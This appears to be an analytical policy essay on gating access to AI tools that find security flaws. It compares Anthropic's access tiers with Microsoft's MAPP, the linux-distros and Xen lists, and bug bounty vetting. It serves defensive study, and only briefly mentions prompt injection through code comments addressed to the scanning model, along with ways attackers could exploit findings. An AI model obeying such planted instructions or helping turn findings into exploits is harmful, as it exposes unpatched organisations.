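These categories follow from Anthropic's view that direct control of the model is the main risk. In August, Anthropic gave the example of a tool that returns a list of suggested patches but doesn't let the user ask the model for an exploit.

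But a patch also points to the flaw. Suppose the tool's patch for a file-transfer server adds a line that rejects filenames longer than 255 characters. Anyone who reads it can guess that longer filenames used to cause trouble at that point, perhaps by overflowing the memory set aside for them. The reader now knows where the flaw is and roughly how to trigger it on any unpatched server.

When Anthropic's Claude Security product scans code with Mythos 5, it labels each finding with the type of weakness, a severity rating and a confidence rating, and suggests a fix. Defenders need this information to decide what to fix first, but it would also help an attacker decide where to start.

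The product withholds a difficult step, turning the flaw into a working exploit. Even Mythos Preview failed at this in most of the ExploitGym cases. However, an attacker could use the finding to build the exploit alone or with an open-weight model, and no operator would see it.

How much this matters depends mostly on whose code the tool scans. If a bank scans software that only it has, the findings are useful only against the bank, which is also the one receiving them. But anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository and scan it, and a flaw in a widely used library could be useful against thousands of companies. Anthropic says Claude Security is for scanning code that the customer owns, but its August announcement describes no check of ownership. Anthropic also offered the Mythos 5 scans to customers on its Enterprise plan without requiring them to join the Cyber Verification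 Program.

Customers may also have some indirect control over the model, because it reads the code they submit, which could include comments written as instructions to the model. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task. If those measures fail, the fixed output format still limits what the customer can get back.

Evidence from actual attacks is mildly reassuring. Todd cites Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or Glasswing members. This suggests that attackers don't exploit most flaws, even serious ones. It is weaker evidence about constrained products, because it doesn't cover flaws that attackers found with those products and kept secret.

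Todd also reports a large backlog of fixes. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached its public disclosure ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. A leaked or stolen finding remains useful to an attacker while the flaw stays open.

Anthropic is right that a tool that returns only patches is safer than direct access to the model. The argument is strong for private code but much weaker for popular open-source code, where the finding itself is valuable. An operator could partly address this by requiring customers to prove that they control the original repository before a scan. For example, customers could add a file that the operator specifies, which a stranger with a copy of the code couldn't do.

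### Bans, refusals and withdrawal

In every tier, including Specialized Access, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent, although this catches only attackers who reveal their intent.

The ban on denial-of-service attacks restricts honest members, because some companies pay testers to find out how much traffic their systems can handle. But a test that gets out of control can shut down a hospital or a power company, and testers have other tools for generating traffic.

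Applicants cannot edit or withdraw an application after submitting it. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends mainly for those whose situation has changed or who have stronger evidence. Applicants who request a higher tier than they qualify for still get the lower one. In July, Anthropic also offered an appeal form and said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Its current guidance is for rejected applicants to reapply.

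A seven-day wait before reapplying barely inconveniences an honest applicant who forgot a document, but it is short enough for an attacker to learn by trial and error. If each review takes two days, an attacker could apply for Defense Access about 40 times a year, changing one detail each time. To prevent this, the operator would have to compare each application with earlier ones, including those submitted under other names with the same documents or devices.

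Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing access gives the operator an option between ignoring a problem and expelling the member. For example, it could move a firm from Red Team to Defense Access, which would stop the exploit work but let other staff keep responding to incidents. The September approval email gave a more specific ground for acting, which was activity outside the uses the member had described. A member who describes their work too narrowly could therefore face action over a legitimate project that came up later.

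## Microsoft's partner program and the open-source early-warning lists

Attackers were studying patches for clues about the flaws they fixed long before AI models could write patches. Microsoft issues most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Companies that make antivirus and network-protection software once had to study these fixes as quickly as attackers did, so they could protect customers who hadn't installed them yet. In 2008 Microsoft created the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give these companies a head start, as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* explains. Its partners learn about flaws before the fixes are public.

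Some open-source projects run similar early-warning lists. The linux-distros list is a private mailing list for organizations that package and distribute Linux. The Xen Project, which makes software for running many virtual machines on one physical server, also has a predisclosure list.

All three programs share confidential warnings that lose much of their value once people install the patch, while someone with a stolen login for an AI model can keep producing new exploits until the operator notices. But the people who run these programs face the same decisions as AI operators about whom to admit and what to do after a leak, and they have been making them for much longer.

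### What Microsoft's partners get, and when

To join MAPP, a company must sell security products that protect Microsoft customers, and it must write its own protections rather than rely on another company's. Products that only detect attacks, without blocking them, don't count. The company must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, show that it can protect Microsoft's data until its release, and disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties.

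Microsoft also excludes companies that make or sell attack tools, including tools for penetration testing. A company that sells such tools might qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access but not for MAPP. Microsoft can check a company's product catalog for these tools, but the catalog won't list work the company does secretly for a government.

Partners receive technical details of each flaw and occasionally proof-of-concept code, which they use to test whether their protections work. How early they receive it depends on their tier:

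| Tier | Notice before the monthly release | Intended partners |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies whose country requires them to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New partners with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and deploy protections well |
| Validate | Not published | Highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance, by invitation |

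Microsoft's summary of the tiers puts all new members in Entry, but its detailed descriptions start them in Entry+ unless they have a reporting duty. The table above follows the detailed descriptions.

Press accounts of the timing also conflict. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* cites a 2025 statement that the first notice went out 14 days before the release. The statement came from Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a program at the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Claims Journal reported that Chinese partners got at least 24 hours' notice. Both may have been right, since Microsoft notifies different partners at different times. Microsoft's figures should take precedence for the current program, and the longest notice period it lists is five days. If any partner still gets 14 days, it is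 probably in Validate.

Partners must keep showing that they use the information they receive. They send Microsoft feedback 10 days after each release, and after 30 days they report which flaws they built protections for and how those protections performed in the field. A company that only wanted to collect early warnings would have little to put in the second report. But Microsoft can't use these reports to detect a partner that protects its customers and also leaks the information.

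Partners that do not meet the requirements face suspension and possibly expulsion. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the admission criteria as objective and measurable but leaves membership decisions to the company's "sole discretion".

### How marked code exposed a leak in 2012

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network. Proof-of-concept code appeared online within hours. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognized his own code in it.

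Auriemma had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative, which quickly denied leaking it. The code leaked online contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, so it had almost certainly passed through Microsoft. Microsoft gave such code to its MAPP partners, so suspicion fell on them.

In May, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security firm, from its partner program. *MAPP Update*, by Microsoft director Yunsun Wee, reports that an investigation found the firm had breached its nondisclosure agreement. Microsoft also tightened its controls, starting with that month's release. According to SecurityWeek, this was the first known violation in the program's history, and DPTech's motive is not publicly known.

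This is the only one of the three suspected MAPP leaks with both physical evidence and a published finding, but Microsoft did not explain how it connected the markers to DPTech. If every partner had received the same marked file, investigators could have used the markers to trace the leak to the program but not to one member.

To identify a member who leaks code, the operator has to send each member a slightly different copy. For example, the code might have seven places where either of two forms works, such as two names for a variable or two orders for a pair of lines. That gives the operator 2⁷, or 128, versions, which is enough for 100 members to have one each. If a version turns up online, the operator looks up who received it.

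This method has several weaknesses. Anyone who rewrites the code removes the marks, and two members who compare their copies can see where they differ. A match shows whose copy leaked, but a thief may have taken it from an honest member. The operator also needs to find the leaked copy. In 2012 someone posted it on the web, but a spy who studies the code and writes his own exploit leaves nothing to compare.

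### Suspicion without proof in 2021 and 2025

In 2021 hackers used flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, in a global campaign that Microsoft blamed on Hafnium, a Chinese espionage group. The campaign compromised tens of thousands of organizations, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Claims Journal reports that Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese partners of leaking information about the flaws. Neither account mentions an expulsion or anything like the markers of 2012.

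The 2025 case concerns SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing and managing documents. More than 400 government agencies and companies suffered breaches, including the US agency responsible for designing and maintaining nuclear weapons. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* gives most of the early dates:

- May: a Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, demonstrated the flaw at Pwn2Own, Trend Micro's hacking contest.
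- 24 June, 3 July and 7 July: Microsoft notified MAPP partners, according to Childs.
- 7 July: attackers began probing and exploiting SharePoint servers, according to Microsoft.
- 8 July: Microsoft released a patch that did not fully fix the flaw.
- 18 July: the security company Eye Security first saw attacks on a large scale, as Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reported.
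- 25 July: Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) revealed that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from MAPP.

The attacks began on 7 July, the day of the last notice, but even if there was a leak, that timing doesn't implicate the partners who heard last. The three notices came 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, and the last two intervals match tiers in the current program, so different partners probably heard on different days. A partner that heard only on 7 July would have had to pass the information on, and someone would have had to build an attack from it, within hours, whereas a partner that heard on 24 June had almost two weeks.

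The timing is also weak evidence that MAPP leaked at all. Microsoft sends notices before every monthly release, so any attack in the two weeks before 8 July would have followed one.

Childs made a better argument from the exploit itself, which got around a patch that Microsoft released only the next day. "A leak happened here somewhere," he told The Register, according to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*. Someone who had seen details of the fix could have designed an attack to avoid it. But an incomplete fix can also fail against an exploit written without knowledge of the fix. If there was a leak, it could also have come from outside the MAPP partners, since the researcher, contest staff and Microsoft employees had known about the flaw for longer. Childs works for the company behind the contest, so he knows the history well but isn't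 a neutral judge of where the leak happened.

Microsoft told reporters that there were "multiple working theories on the cause" and did not comment on what its investigation had found. FDD's brief goes further than this evidence allows by treating Microsoft's later restriction on Chinese partners as apparent confirmation that Beijing was passing MAPP information to hackers. A company can restrict access as a precaution without having found a leak. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, suggested to Claims Journal that Microsoft had probably felt pressure to act because of the attention on China's operations.

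### Restricting members by the laws they live under

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments. It disclosed the change in August. A company spokesman said these partners would get a general written description when the patch came out, but under its current rules, Microsoft sends it six hours earlier. The change affected at least a dozen Chinese companies. Without the code, their engineers have to reconstruct an attack from the description before they can test a protection against it.

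The best argument for such a rule is that a government can compel even an honest company to report the flaws it learns about. A 2021 Chinese law requires any company or researcher that finds a flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, and a private agreement with Microsoft doesn't override that law. Checking a company's record or interviewing its managers would not help, because the risk doesn't depend on their intentions. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, called the change "fantastic" and said Chinese partners clearly have to respond to incentives from their government.

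It is less certain that the 48-hour law covers MAPP warnings, because a partner that hears about a flaw from Microsoft may not count as having identified it. FDD also cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to assist intelligence work. That law is a better basis for Microsoft's rule because it could apply to any information a partner holds, however the partner obtained it.

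An operator can also keep the law from forcing early disclosure by making its notice shorter than the 48-hour reporting deadline. A company that hears five days before a patch and waits until the deadline would report the flaw to the ministry three days before the public learned of it. With 24 hours' notice, the deadline falls a day after the patch, and with six hours' notice, almost two days after. A willing company could still report at once. Microsoft made its notice shorter than the deadline and also withheld the code.

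The main objection is that the rule punishes companies for where they are based. Mei Danowski, who writes about China's cybersecurity industry, told The Wire China that VenusTech and NSFOCUS are long-established companies with large global businesses (*Microsoft's Hacking Headache*, 2025). In her view, it was reasonable for Microsoft to choose them if they were not on a sanctions list. The same article cites experts who say Chinese security companies stand out for their willingness to get involved in offensive hacking as well as defense. Even so, Microsoft's rule covers every partner under such a law, however careful the partner is. These partners' customers also lose some protection, although they had no part in any leak.

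The disagreement depends mainly on whether the operator can tell which companies leak. If Microsoft could do so reliably, it should expel only those partners, as it did with DPTech. But in 2021 it suspected partners and published no finding, and in 2025 it could not publicly settle whether MAPP was the source. An operator that rarely catches leakers has a reasonable case for giving less to every company under the same legal pressure, as long as it says this is why and doesn't present the rule as a finding of guilt. AI companies face a similar choice when they limit their models by nationality.

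Moving the partners to a lower tier was also better than expelling them, because the companies still get some warning but the information they get is much less useful to a spy. The rule does not protect against a dishonest partner in a country without such laws.

### Two lists that publish their rules

The linux-distros list has 20 member organizations, including Debian, Red Hat, Amazon and one of Microsoft's Linux teams. Its administrators belong to Openwall, a security project that also runs oss-security, a public mailing list for flaws in open-source software. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets nine conditions for membership. An applicant must maintain a Unix-like operating system with users outside its organization, and take part in the relevant public communities. It must also have at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within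 10 days of a flaw becoming known.

This record is unusually good evidence because anyone can check it, faking it would take a year of real work, and a volunteer project can have one as easily as a corporation. It also shows whether early warning would help, since users of a distribution that takes months to fix a flaw gain little from an extra week.

Someone must also vouch for at least one person on the applicant's team. The voucher can be a member of the private list, or a person unconnected to the applicant who has been active on oss-security for years. Once admitted, the new member can vouch for colleagues. When AlmaLinux applied, a member from CloudLinux vouched for it, and the list's administrator accepted this because the member had been on the list for a long time, according to *AlmaLinux Distros List Application*. CloudLinux started AlmaLinux. The rules allow members to vouch for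 applicants they have a stake in, but this adds little independent evidence. The policy also has no penalty for vouching for someone who later leaks.

Xen selects organizations by what they do with the software. Xen Project's *Security policy* admits public hosting companies, vendors and distributors of systems that use Xen, and organizations that run it on a large scale (roughly 300,000 virtual machines or more). Volunteer projects can qualify too. A project with two or three developers each working three or four hours a week will very likely get in, while a single developer working a few hours a month probably won't.

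Applicants write to a public mailing list and link to ordinary web pages that show what they offer and how to report flaws to them. The Xen security team is not allowed to accept an incomplete application, and applicants can appeal a rejection. The project adopted this system after struggling to handle applications in 2014. Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014) describes how, after news coverage of one flaw, the team had to improvise a way to track membership applications while the flaw was still secret. The project's change history lists 27 new members between 26 September and 1 October that year, compared with none in the previous 12 months.

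Such a rush is dangerous for any early-warning program. Honest hosting companies apply because they have heard that something serious is coming, and an attacker would too. The operator then has to decide quickly, when membership is most valuable. The 2015 rules help because they leave the team less to judge. The program could also make new members wait until the current embargo ends, though that would leave some legitimate hosts and their customers exposed.

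Members of linux-distros may share a warning only with colleagues who need it to prepare a fix. They also may not ship a fix early, even without explaining it, because the changed program would reveal the flaw. Xen members may share material with other members' security teams, and the project normally lets them patch their own servers during the embargo, which a hosting company can do without giving outsiders the new code.

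Membership of the Xen list therefore gives members a commercial advantage, because their customers can be safe before a rival's customers know of the problem. The project has worried about whether this is fair since at least 2012, when it debated in *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* whether large companies that use Xen indirectly should have their own places on the list. Its later *Security disclosure process discussion update* proposed admitting software projects and vendors of any size.

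| | MAPP | linux-distros | Xen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Commercial products and in-house protections | Public record of fast fixes, plus a voucher | Public proof of providing or using Xen services |
| Where applications happen | Privately, on Microsoft's portal | In public | In public |
| Usual or maximum notice | 6 hours to 5 days in the published tiers | 14 days at most | About two working weeks |
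| Contact | The company | Named individuals with their own encryption keys | A shared team address |
| Duty after a leak | Covered by a confidential contract | Tell the list at once, investigate, report the extent and the remedy | Not specified |
| Country rule | Lowest tier if the law requires reporting | None | None |

Individual contact addresses make it easier to see who received a warning, but a shared address keeps working when someone leaves.

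Members of linux-distros also do jobs for the group. Amazon, for example, watches public channels for leaks, with SUSE as its backup. Members are expected to show actual contributions after they join, but the policy has no procedure for removing one that doesn't, or one that leaks. Openwall (2025) took Chrome OS off the list in July of that year without giving a reason in the edit note. Xen's policy doesn't explain how to expel a leaker either, and both lists explain admission much more clearly than removal. Xen's change history records the removal of Intel, Google, Linode and iWeb. For Intel, it cites a membership review and a clause about telling hardware makers when a particular flaw requires it, which suggests that Intel lost automatic notice because it didn't need it.

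Members of Xen's early-warning list include Alibaba, Huawei and Qihoo 360. They receive full advisories and patches about two weeks before the public, while Microsoft gives its Chinese partners a written description six hours ahead. If legal exposure justifies Microsoft's rule, it is also a problem for Xen, which has chosen to rely on its members' promises.

### How long an embargo can last

An embargo is the period in which people told of a flaw early must keep it secret. On linux-distros the limit is 14 days, though less than seven is preferred. Xen usually takes one working week to prepare an advisory and then gives members two more working weeks before publication. If attackers are already using the flaw, Xen publishes immediately.

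Members can be tempted to push for a disclosure date that suits them. In December 2025 a Xen developer proposed a remedy in *embargo control and crediting of discoverer* (2025), and the project adopted it the next month. The person who found the flaw still negotiates the original date, but once members have the advisory, only the security team can agree to change it, so members gain nothing by pressuring the finder.

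Openwall (2026) counted 139 reports to its private lists from January to October, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. Of these, 91 came in the first seven months, up from 44 in the same months a year earlier (Openwall, 2025).

Some entries in the 2026 figures run far past the limit. The longest, at 57.65 days, was a report whose sender had asked for 90 days. The eventual public post described it as "AI slop". The count also continues until someone posts to oss-security, even if the flaw is already public elsewhere. A flaw in the text tool GNU sed is therefore counted as 32 days, although it became public after 11.

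Embargoes that end early are a more serious problem. In May 2026 a researcher asked for five days of secrecy for Dirty Frag, a flaw that let an ordinary user take over a machine running any major version of Linux. The embargo lasted just under four hours. A week later, another Linux flaw became public after about three and a half hours, though it was due to stay secret until 20 May.

AI makes long embargoes harder to justify, because secrecy helps defenders only while attackers haven't found the same flaw. If an attacker has a 1% chance each day of finding it independently, the chance over 14 days is about 13%. If better tools raise the daily chance to 10%, the 14-day chance rises to about 77%. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security fixes for the cloud software OpenStack. Stanley is tempted to assume that others can easily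 find anything a researcher found with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such reports. Coopersmith adds that other maintainers, including those of the Linux kernel, seem to agree.

Dropping embargoes completely would reveal every flaw before a fix was ready, including to attackers who could not have found it themselves. For most flaws, a few days of secrecy is probably still worthwhile if members can ship a fix in that time. But each day of secrecy now adds less safety, so the case for a large membership or a long notice period is weaker than when Microsoft and Openwall first set their rules.

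### A dispute over France's response team

In July 2021 Vates, a software company that builds products on Xen, asked the Xen Project to admit France's national computer emergency response team (CERT) to its pre-disclosure list. The CERT helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. It could not meet the normal criteria because it had to keep secret who used Xen and where. The company's request, *Suggested changes to the admission policy of the vulnerability pre-disclosure list* (Schulz, 2021), proposed a new category for national CERTs.

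Jan Beulich, a Xen developer, asked what the CERT would do with a warning it couldn't pass on. The organizations it advises would be unprotected when the flaw became public, unless they joined the list themselves. He said he couldn't help suspecting that information might reach them anyway. He also worried about precedent, since some countries might leave this work to a private body, and about giving governments knowledge of flaws, which has uses other than defense.

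Schulz replied that a CERT connects reports from many sources. Several flaws in Xen might mean little alone, but a lot if a rival product had a similar batch at the same time. Early notice would also help the team plan which systems to patch first. He rejected the suspicion of leaks, saying that CERTs are public bodies that answer to their parliaments. Confusing them with intelligence agencies, he said, was like confusing the CIA with the New York fire department.

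George Dunlap, another Xen developer, was open to admitting national CERTs but wanted a better reason. Anyone can sign up for Xen's public advisories, and the project announces in advance when new ones are coming. A CERT could have staff ready on the day and do everything Schulz had described, so Dunlap asked what it would gain from having the details two weeks sooner.

Schulz added that the CERT was ultimately responsible for protecting a set of secure government systems that run on Xen. This was his best argument, since early notice could let someone patch those systems before attackers knew of the flaw. It also supported admitting the CERT as a Xen user, which would not have required a new category, although the secrecy rules made its use of Xen hard to prove in public. The discussion ended there without a decision, and no national CERT is on the current list. Microsoft similarly lets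 CERTs join a side program that supplies threat data but doesn't give them the early guidance.

Dunlap's question is a good admission test because it doesn't require anyone to judge the applicant's character. The French team may have been entirely trustworthy, but every extra recipient is another place where a secret can leak. An operator should therefore ask even a trusted applicant what it would do with early access that it couldn't do later.

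## Bug bounty platforms

Many companies that pay outsiders to report flaws use a bug bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which collects the reports, helps check them and records each researcher's work. HackerOne lets strangers start with little more than an ID check, then uses the quality of their reports to decide how much further to trust them, whereas the linux-distros list requires a year of public work before it will admit anyone.

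### How HackerOne scores its researchers

A new researcher starts with a reputation of 100 points. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists how each report changes the total:

| Outcome of the report | Points |
|---|---|
| The company accepts it as a real flaw | +7 |
| Duplicate of a real flaw that nobody has yet fixed or published | +2 |
| Informative, but needs no action | 0 |
| Not applicable, for example because it doesn't show a real flaw | −5 |
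| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the company's other payments. It adds 50 if it is at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the payments vary) above average, and 25 if it is above average by less than that. Smaller bounties add 15, or 10 if they are more than one standard deviation below average. A $2,000 payment could earn 50 points from a small firm and 10 from a large one.

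HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines two averages based on these points. Signal is the average number of points per report, ignoring bounties. It leaves out duplicates and informative reports, runs from −10 to 7, and measures how often a researcher is right. Impact is the average number of points per bounty. It runs from 0 to 50 and measures how serious the findings are. A researcher needs more than three closed reports to get a signal score and more than three bounties to get an impact score.

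Suppose a researcher called Maya submits 12 reports. Companies accept six, mark two as duplicates and one as informative, and reject three as not applicable. That gives her 42 + 4 − 15 = 31 points. Five of the accepted reports also win bounties, worth 25, 15, 15, 10 and 10 points, or 75 in all. Her scores are:

- **Reputation:** 100 + 31 + 75 = 206
- **Signal:** (42 − 15) / 9 = 3, counting the six accepted and three rejected reports
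- **Impact:** 75 / 5 = 15

If a share *p* of a researcher's counted reports are valid and the rest are not applicable, signal equals 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 5. A signal of 0 then means about 42% of the reports were valid, 1 means half, and 4 means three-quarters.

Signal is much harder than reputation to inflate by submitting more reports. Someone who submits 100 reports, of which 30 are valid and earn the smallest bounties while 70 are not applicable, gains 160 points of reputation but has a signal of −1.4.

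These scores count only what a researcher submits, so none of them measures honesty directly. If Maya had found ten real flaws, reported six and sold the other four to a broker, her scores would be the same.

### How a record leads to more access

Many bounties are private, so only invited researchers can take part or even know that they exist. To be invited, a researcher needs an established reputation, a signal of at least 0 and no conduct violations, according to HackerOne's *Invitations*. HackerOne checks each day whether a private bounty has received enough reports in the past 30 days, and invites more people if it hasn't. Maya's chances of being invited therefore depend on demand as well as her record.

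Researchers with high scores get most of the first invitations. HackerOne's *Fair and Transparent Hacker Invitations* explains that the company gives signal as much weight as reputation because reputation favors people who have been on the platform longer. Newcomers who submit accurate reports can therefore compete with veterans.

HackerOne now also requires an ID check before anyone can submit a report to a paid bounty. Veriff, an outside company, examines a physical document, and researchers must renew the check every year. HackerOne's *ID Verification* rules out exceptions for people whose documents Veriff doesn't support. HackerOne permanently bans anyone who gets someone else to complete the check. Vulnerability disclosure programs, which accept reports without necessarily paying for them, still don't require ID.

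The most sensitive bounties can require HackerOne Clear, a status that involves a criminal background check. HackerOne's *Background Checks* sets minimums of 4 for signal, 15 for impact and $15,000 for lifetime earnings. Maya meets only the impact minimum. Three more valid reports in a row would raise her signal to 4, but she might need many more to reach $15,000. If she qualifies, another outside company, Checkr, reviews the past seven years of her record and repeats the check regularly. Researchers in Israel, Hong Kong and about a dozen other places can't get this status because HackerOne treats such checks as illegal there.

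A criminal background check finds only people with convictions, so a thief who has never been convicted would pass. The work record adds evidence that the person has dealt acceptably with companies over many reports, under an identity HackerOne has checked.

### Synack's entry steps and gateway

Synack does most of its vetting before a researcher touches a customer's system. Its network, the Synack Red Team, has more than 1,500 researchers, who work as contractors. Synack describes six stages:

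1. **Résumé review:** Synack checks that the applicant has relevant experience.
2. **Wait list:** It gives priority to the skills and regions that its customers need.
3. **Skills test:** Applicants compete in a private hacking contest on Hack The Box, a training site.
4. **Interview:** Synack assesses how well the applicant would fit the team and asks for required declarations.
5. **Background and ID check:** Customers require this before anyone works on their systems.
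6. **Training:** New researchers learn how to use the platform and what the testing rules are.

Some certifications let applicants skip early stages. OSCE³, an advanced certification from the training company OffSec, lets them skip the first three. Synack lists no certification that replaces the interview or the background check. Members can also refer people, but an ordinary referral only gives the applicant priority in the résumé review. A referral therefore counts for much less than vouching on linux-distros.

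Synack has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, according to its *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*. Some of those rejected will have failed the skills test, and others may have had skills that no customer needed at the time, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that Synack found the applicant untrustworthy. Synack doesn't publish how many people it rejects at each stage, so the acceptance rate gives little indication of how well the background check or interview works.

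After admitting researchers, Synack relies heavily on recording their traffic. According to Desmond in *Securing at the Rate of Innovation*, researchers must connect to a virtual desktop before they start testing, and their traffic then passes through a gateway called LaunchPoint on its way to the customer. Synack records and timestamps the full contents of this traffic, and the customer can pause all testing with one button.

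Suppose someone copies a customer's payroll database. Synack can search the gateway's traffic to see whether a researcher did it through the gateway. If a researcher instead noted the flaw and exploited it later from a home computer, the gateway would have no record of the theft. It would still show who had found the flaw, which gives investigators a short list of suspects. The gateway also doesn't cover misuse by a platform's own staff, such as the HackerOne employee who took researchers' reports.

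Synack does not run paid public bounties, to avoid incentives that "may encourage, or cover for, less than ethical hacking." If a company invites everyone to attack it for money, an intruder caught in its systems can claim to have been hunting for a bounty. That excuse is much less plausible when testing is limited to a closed group whose authorized tests should come through a gateway.

HackerOne also has a gateway that records packets, but Synack requires all of its researchers to use one.

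### What gets a researcher banned

HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* covers behavior from rude comments to blackmail. It defines unsafe testing broadly, to include disrupting a service, using logins that the company hasn't approved, and taking more data than is necessary to demonstrate a flaw. It also prohibits selling or sharing an account. The usual penalties depend on the violation:

| Violation | First offense | 12-month ban | Permanent ban |
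|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe testing | Educational message | Fifth offense | Sixth offense |
| Duplicate accounts or inflating reputation | Warning | Fourth | Fifth |
| Mass submission of poor or unverified reports | Final warning | Second | Third |
| Publishing a flaw without coordination | Final warning | None | Second |
| Extortion or evading a ban | Permanent ban | None | First |

HackerOne calls these penalties a general floor but reserves the right to impose harsher or lighter ones. Warnings normally expire after 12 months, so someone who tests unsafely every 18 months might never reach a ban.

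That leniency is sensible for a researcher who accidentally crashes a server but much harder to justify for one who deliberately copies a whole database, which falls under the same heading. HackerOne can skip steps in such a case, but researchers can't tell from the table when it will.

Bugcrowd adds up a researcher's points across all violations. Under its *Platform Behavior Standards*, testing out of scope adds one point, threatening to publish a flaw adds three, and publishing it adds four. A total of one point brings a coaching message, four a temporary suspension and five a ban. Violations worth one or two points normally expire after 12 months, while those worth four or five never do. A researcher who published a flaw years ago could therefore face a ban for testing out of scope once today.

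### How a researcher can contest a decision

Researchers on HackerOne can request mediation if they think a company has handled a report unfairly, for example by paying less than it promised. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the platform asks the company to try to settle the dispute within three business days, then reviews the evidence if that fails. The platform sometimes pays the researcher from its own fund.

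However, mediation is open only to researchers with a signal above 0. Suppose a newcomer has submitted four reports. The company accepts one and closes three as not applicable, which gives her a signal of −2. If two of those closures were mistakes, her signal should have been 4. But she can't use mediation to correct them, because the mistakes made her ineligible.

Researchers have even fewer options after a ban. HackerOne's mediation team also investigates conduct complaints, reviewing the reports involved and the researcher's history before HackerOne decides on a penalty. According to its training site, HackerOne assumes good intent and speaks to everyone involved where appropriate. But its code of conduct sets out no appeal to anyone outside that process.

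Bugcrowd describes its decisions as final, though a researcher can discuss one through a support ticket. A banned researcher can request reinstatement after a full year, which is a long wait for an honest person who depends on bounties for income. Both platforms at least publish a scale of usual penalties, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Bad reports were common long before AI could write them. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, which the company last edited in 2015, put the average share of valid reports on its platform at 19%. AI has made bad reports much easier to write, but people still have to check them. If a report describes an attack on a function that doesn't exist, someone who knows the code may have to search for the function before rejecting the report.

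In 2026 several companies and projects restricted who could report flaws to them, or how many:

- **January:** Node.js, which makes software for running JavaScript outside a browser, began requiring a HackerOne signal of at least 1. It had received more than 30 reports in a month, more than its team could handle. Newer researchers can still submit a limited number.
- **End of January:** curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.
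- **May:** Bugcrowd introduced mandatory ID checks for the paid bounties it manages.
- **July:** GitHub created a permanent invitation-only tier for researchers with a record of good work, who get faster responses and $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, linked the new structure to AI.
- **August:** Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open, as Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, reported.
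- **October:** Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reported on a freeze of Google's bounty for open-source software.

ID checks became important because a bad score doesn't deter a researcher who can abandon it. Someone whose signal has fallen to −4 could open a new account and start again with 100 points. Bugcrowd found that many poor reports came from new or rotating accounts, and that some people used several accounts to get around its penalties. HackerOne also wants reputations to stay tied to verified identities, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. An AI operator has the same problem if an expelled member can reapply under another name.

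Bugcrowd also saw attempts to use its verdicts to train AI systems. A person could submit thousands of machine-written reports, record which ones the platform accepted, and train a model to write more like those. This automates the trial and error that an attacker could use against Anthropic's application process.

Bugcrowd announced bans for accounts that submit at least 10 invalid reports, without saying over what period. Taken literally, this would ban a researcher with 200 valid reports and 10 invalid ones. A limit based on the share of valid reports, like the one Node.js adopted, is fairer to people who submit many reports. Bugcrowd's other main measure is also better targeted than the ban. It limits how many reports an account with a poor record can have waiting for review, which slows mass submission without excluding anyone.

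Much of the burden falls on newcomers, because they have no record. They can start with unpaid disclosure programs, but some of those on HackerOne don't count toward reputation. Experienced researchers are affected too. Because AI also makes valid reports easier to produce, a long list of accepted findings is weaker evidence of skill than it was a few years ago, although it still shows that the researcher reported those flaws properly.

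### Why an AI model is different

A bug bounty platform mainly gives researchers permission to test systems. A researcher could already attack a company's public website before joining HackerOne, and the platform adds legal authorization, payment and perhaps a test account. If HackerOne bans her, she loses those things but keeps her skills. An AI operator, by contrast, may give her an ability she didn't have, and she can use it against systems whose owners never agreed to be tested.

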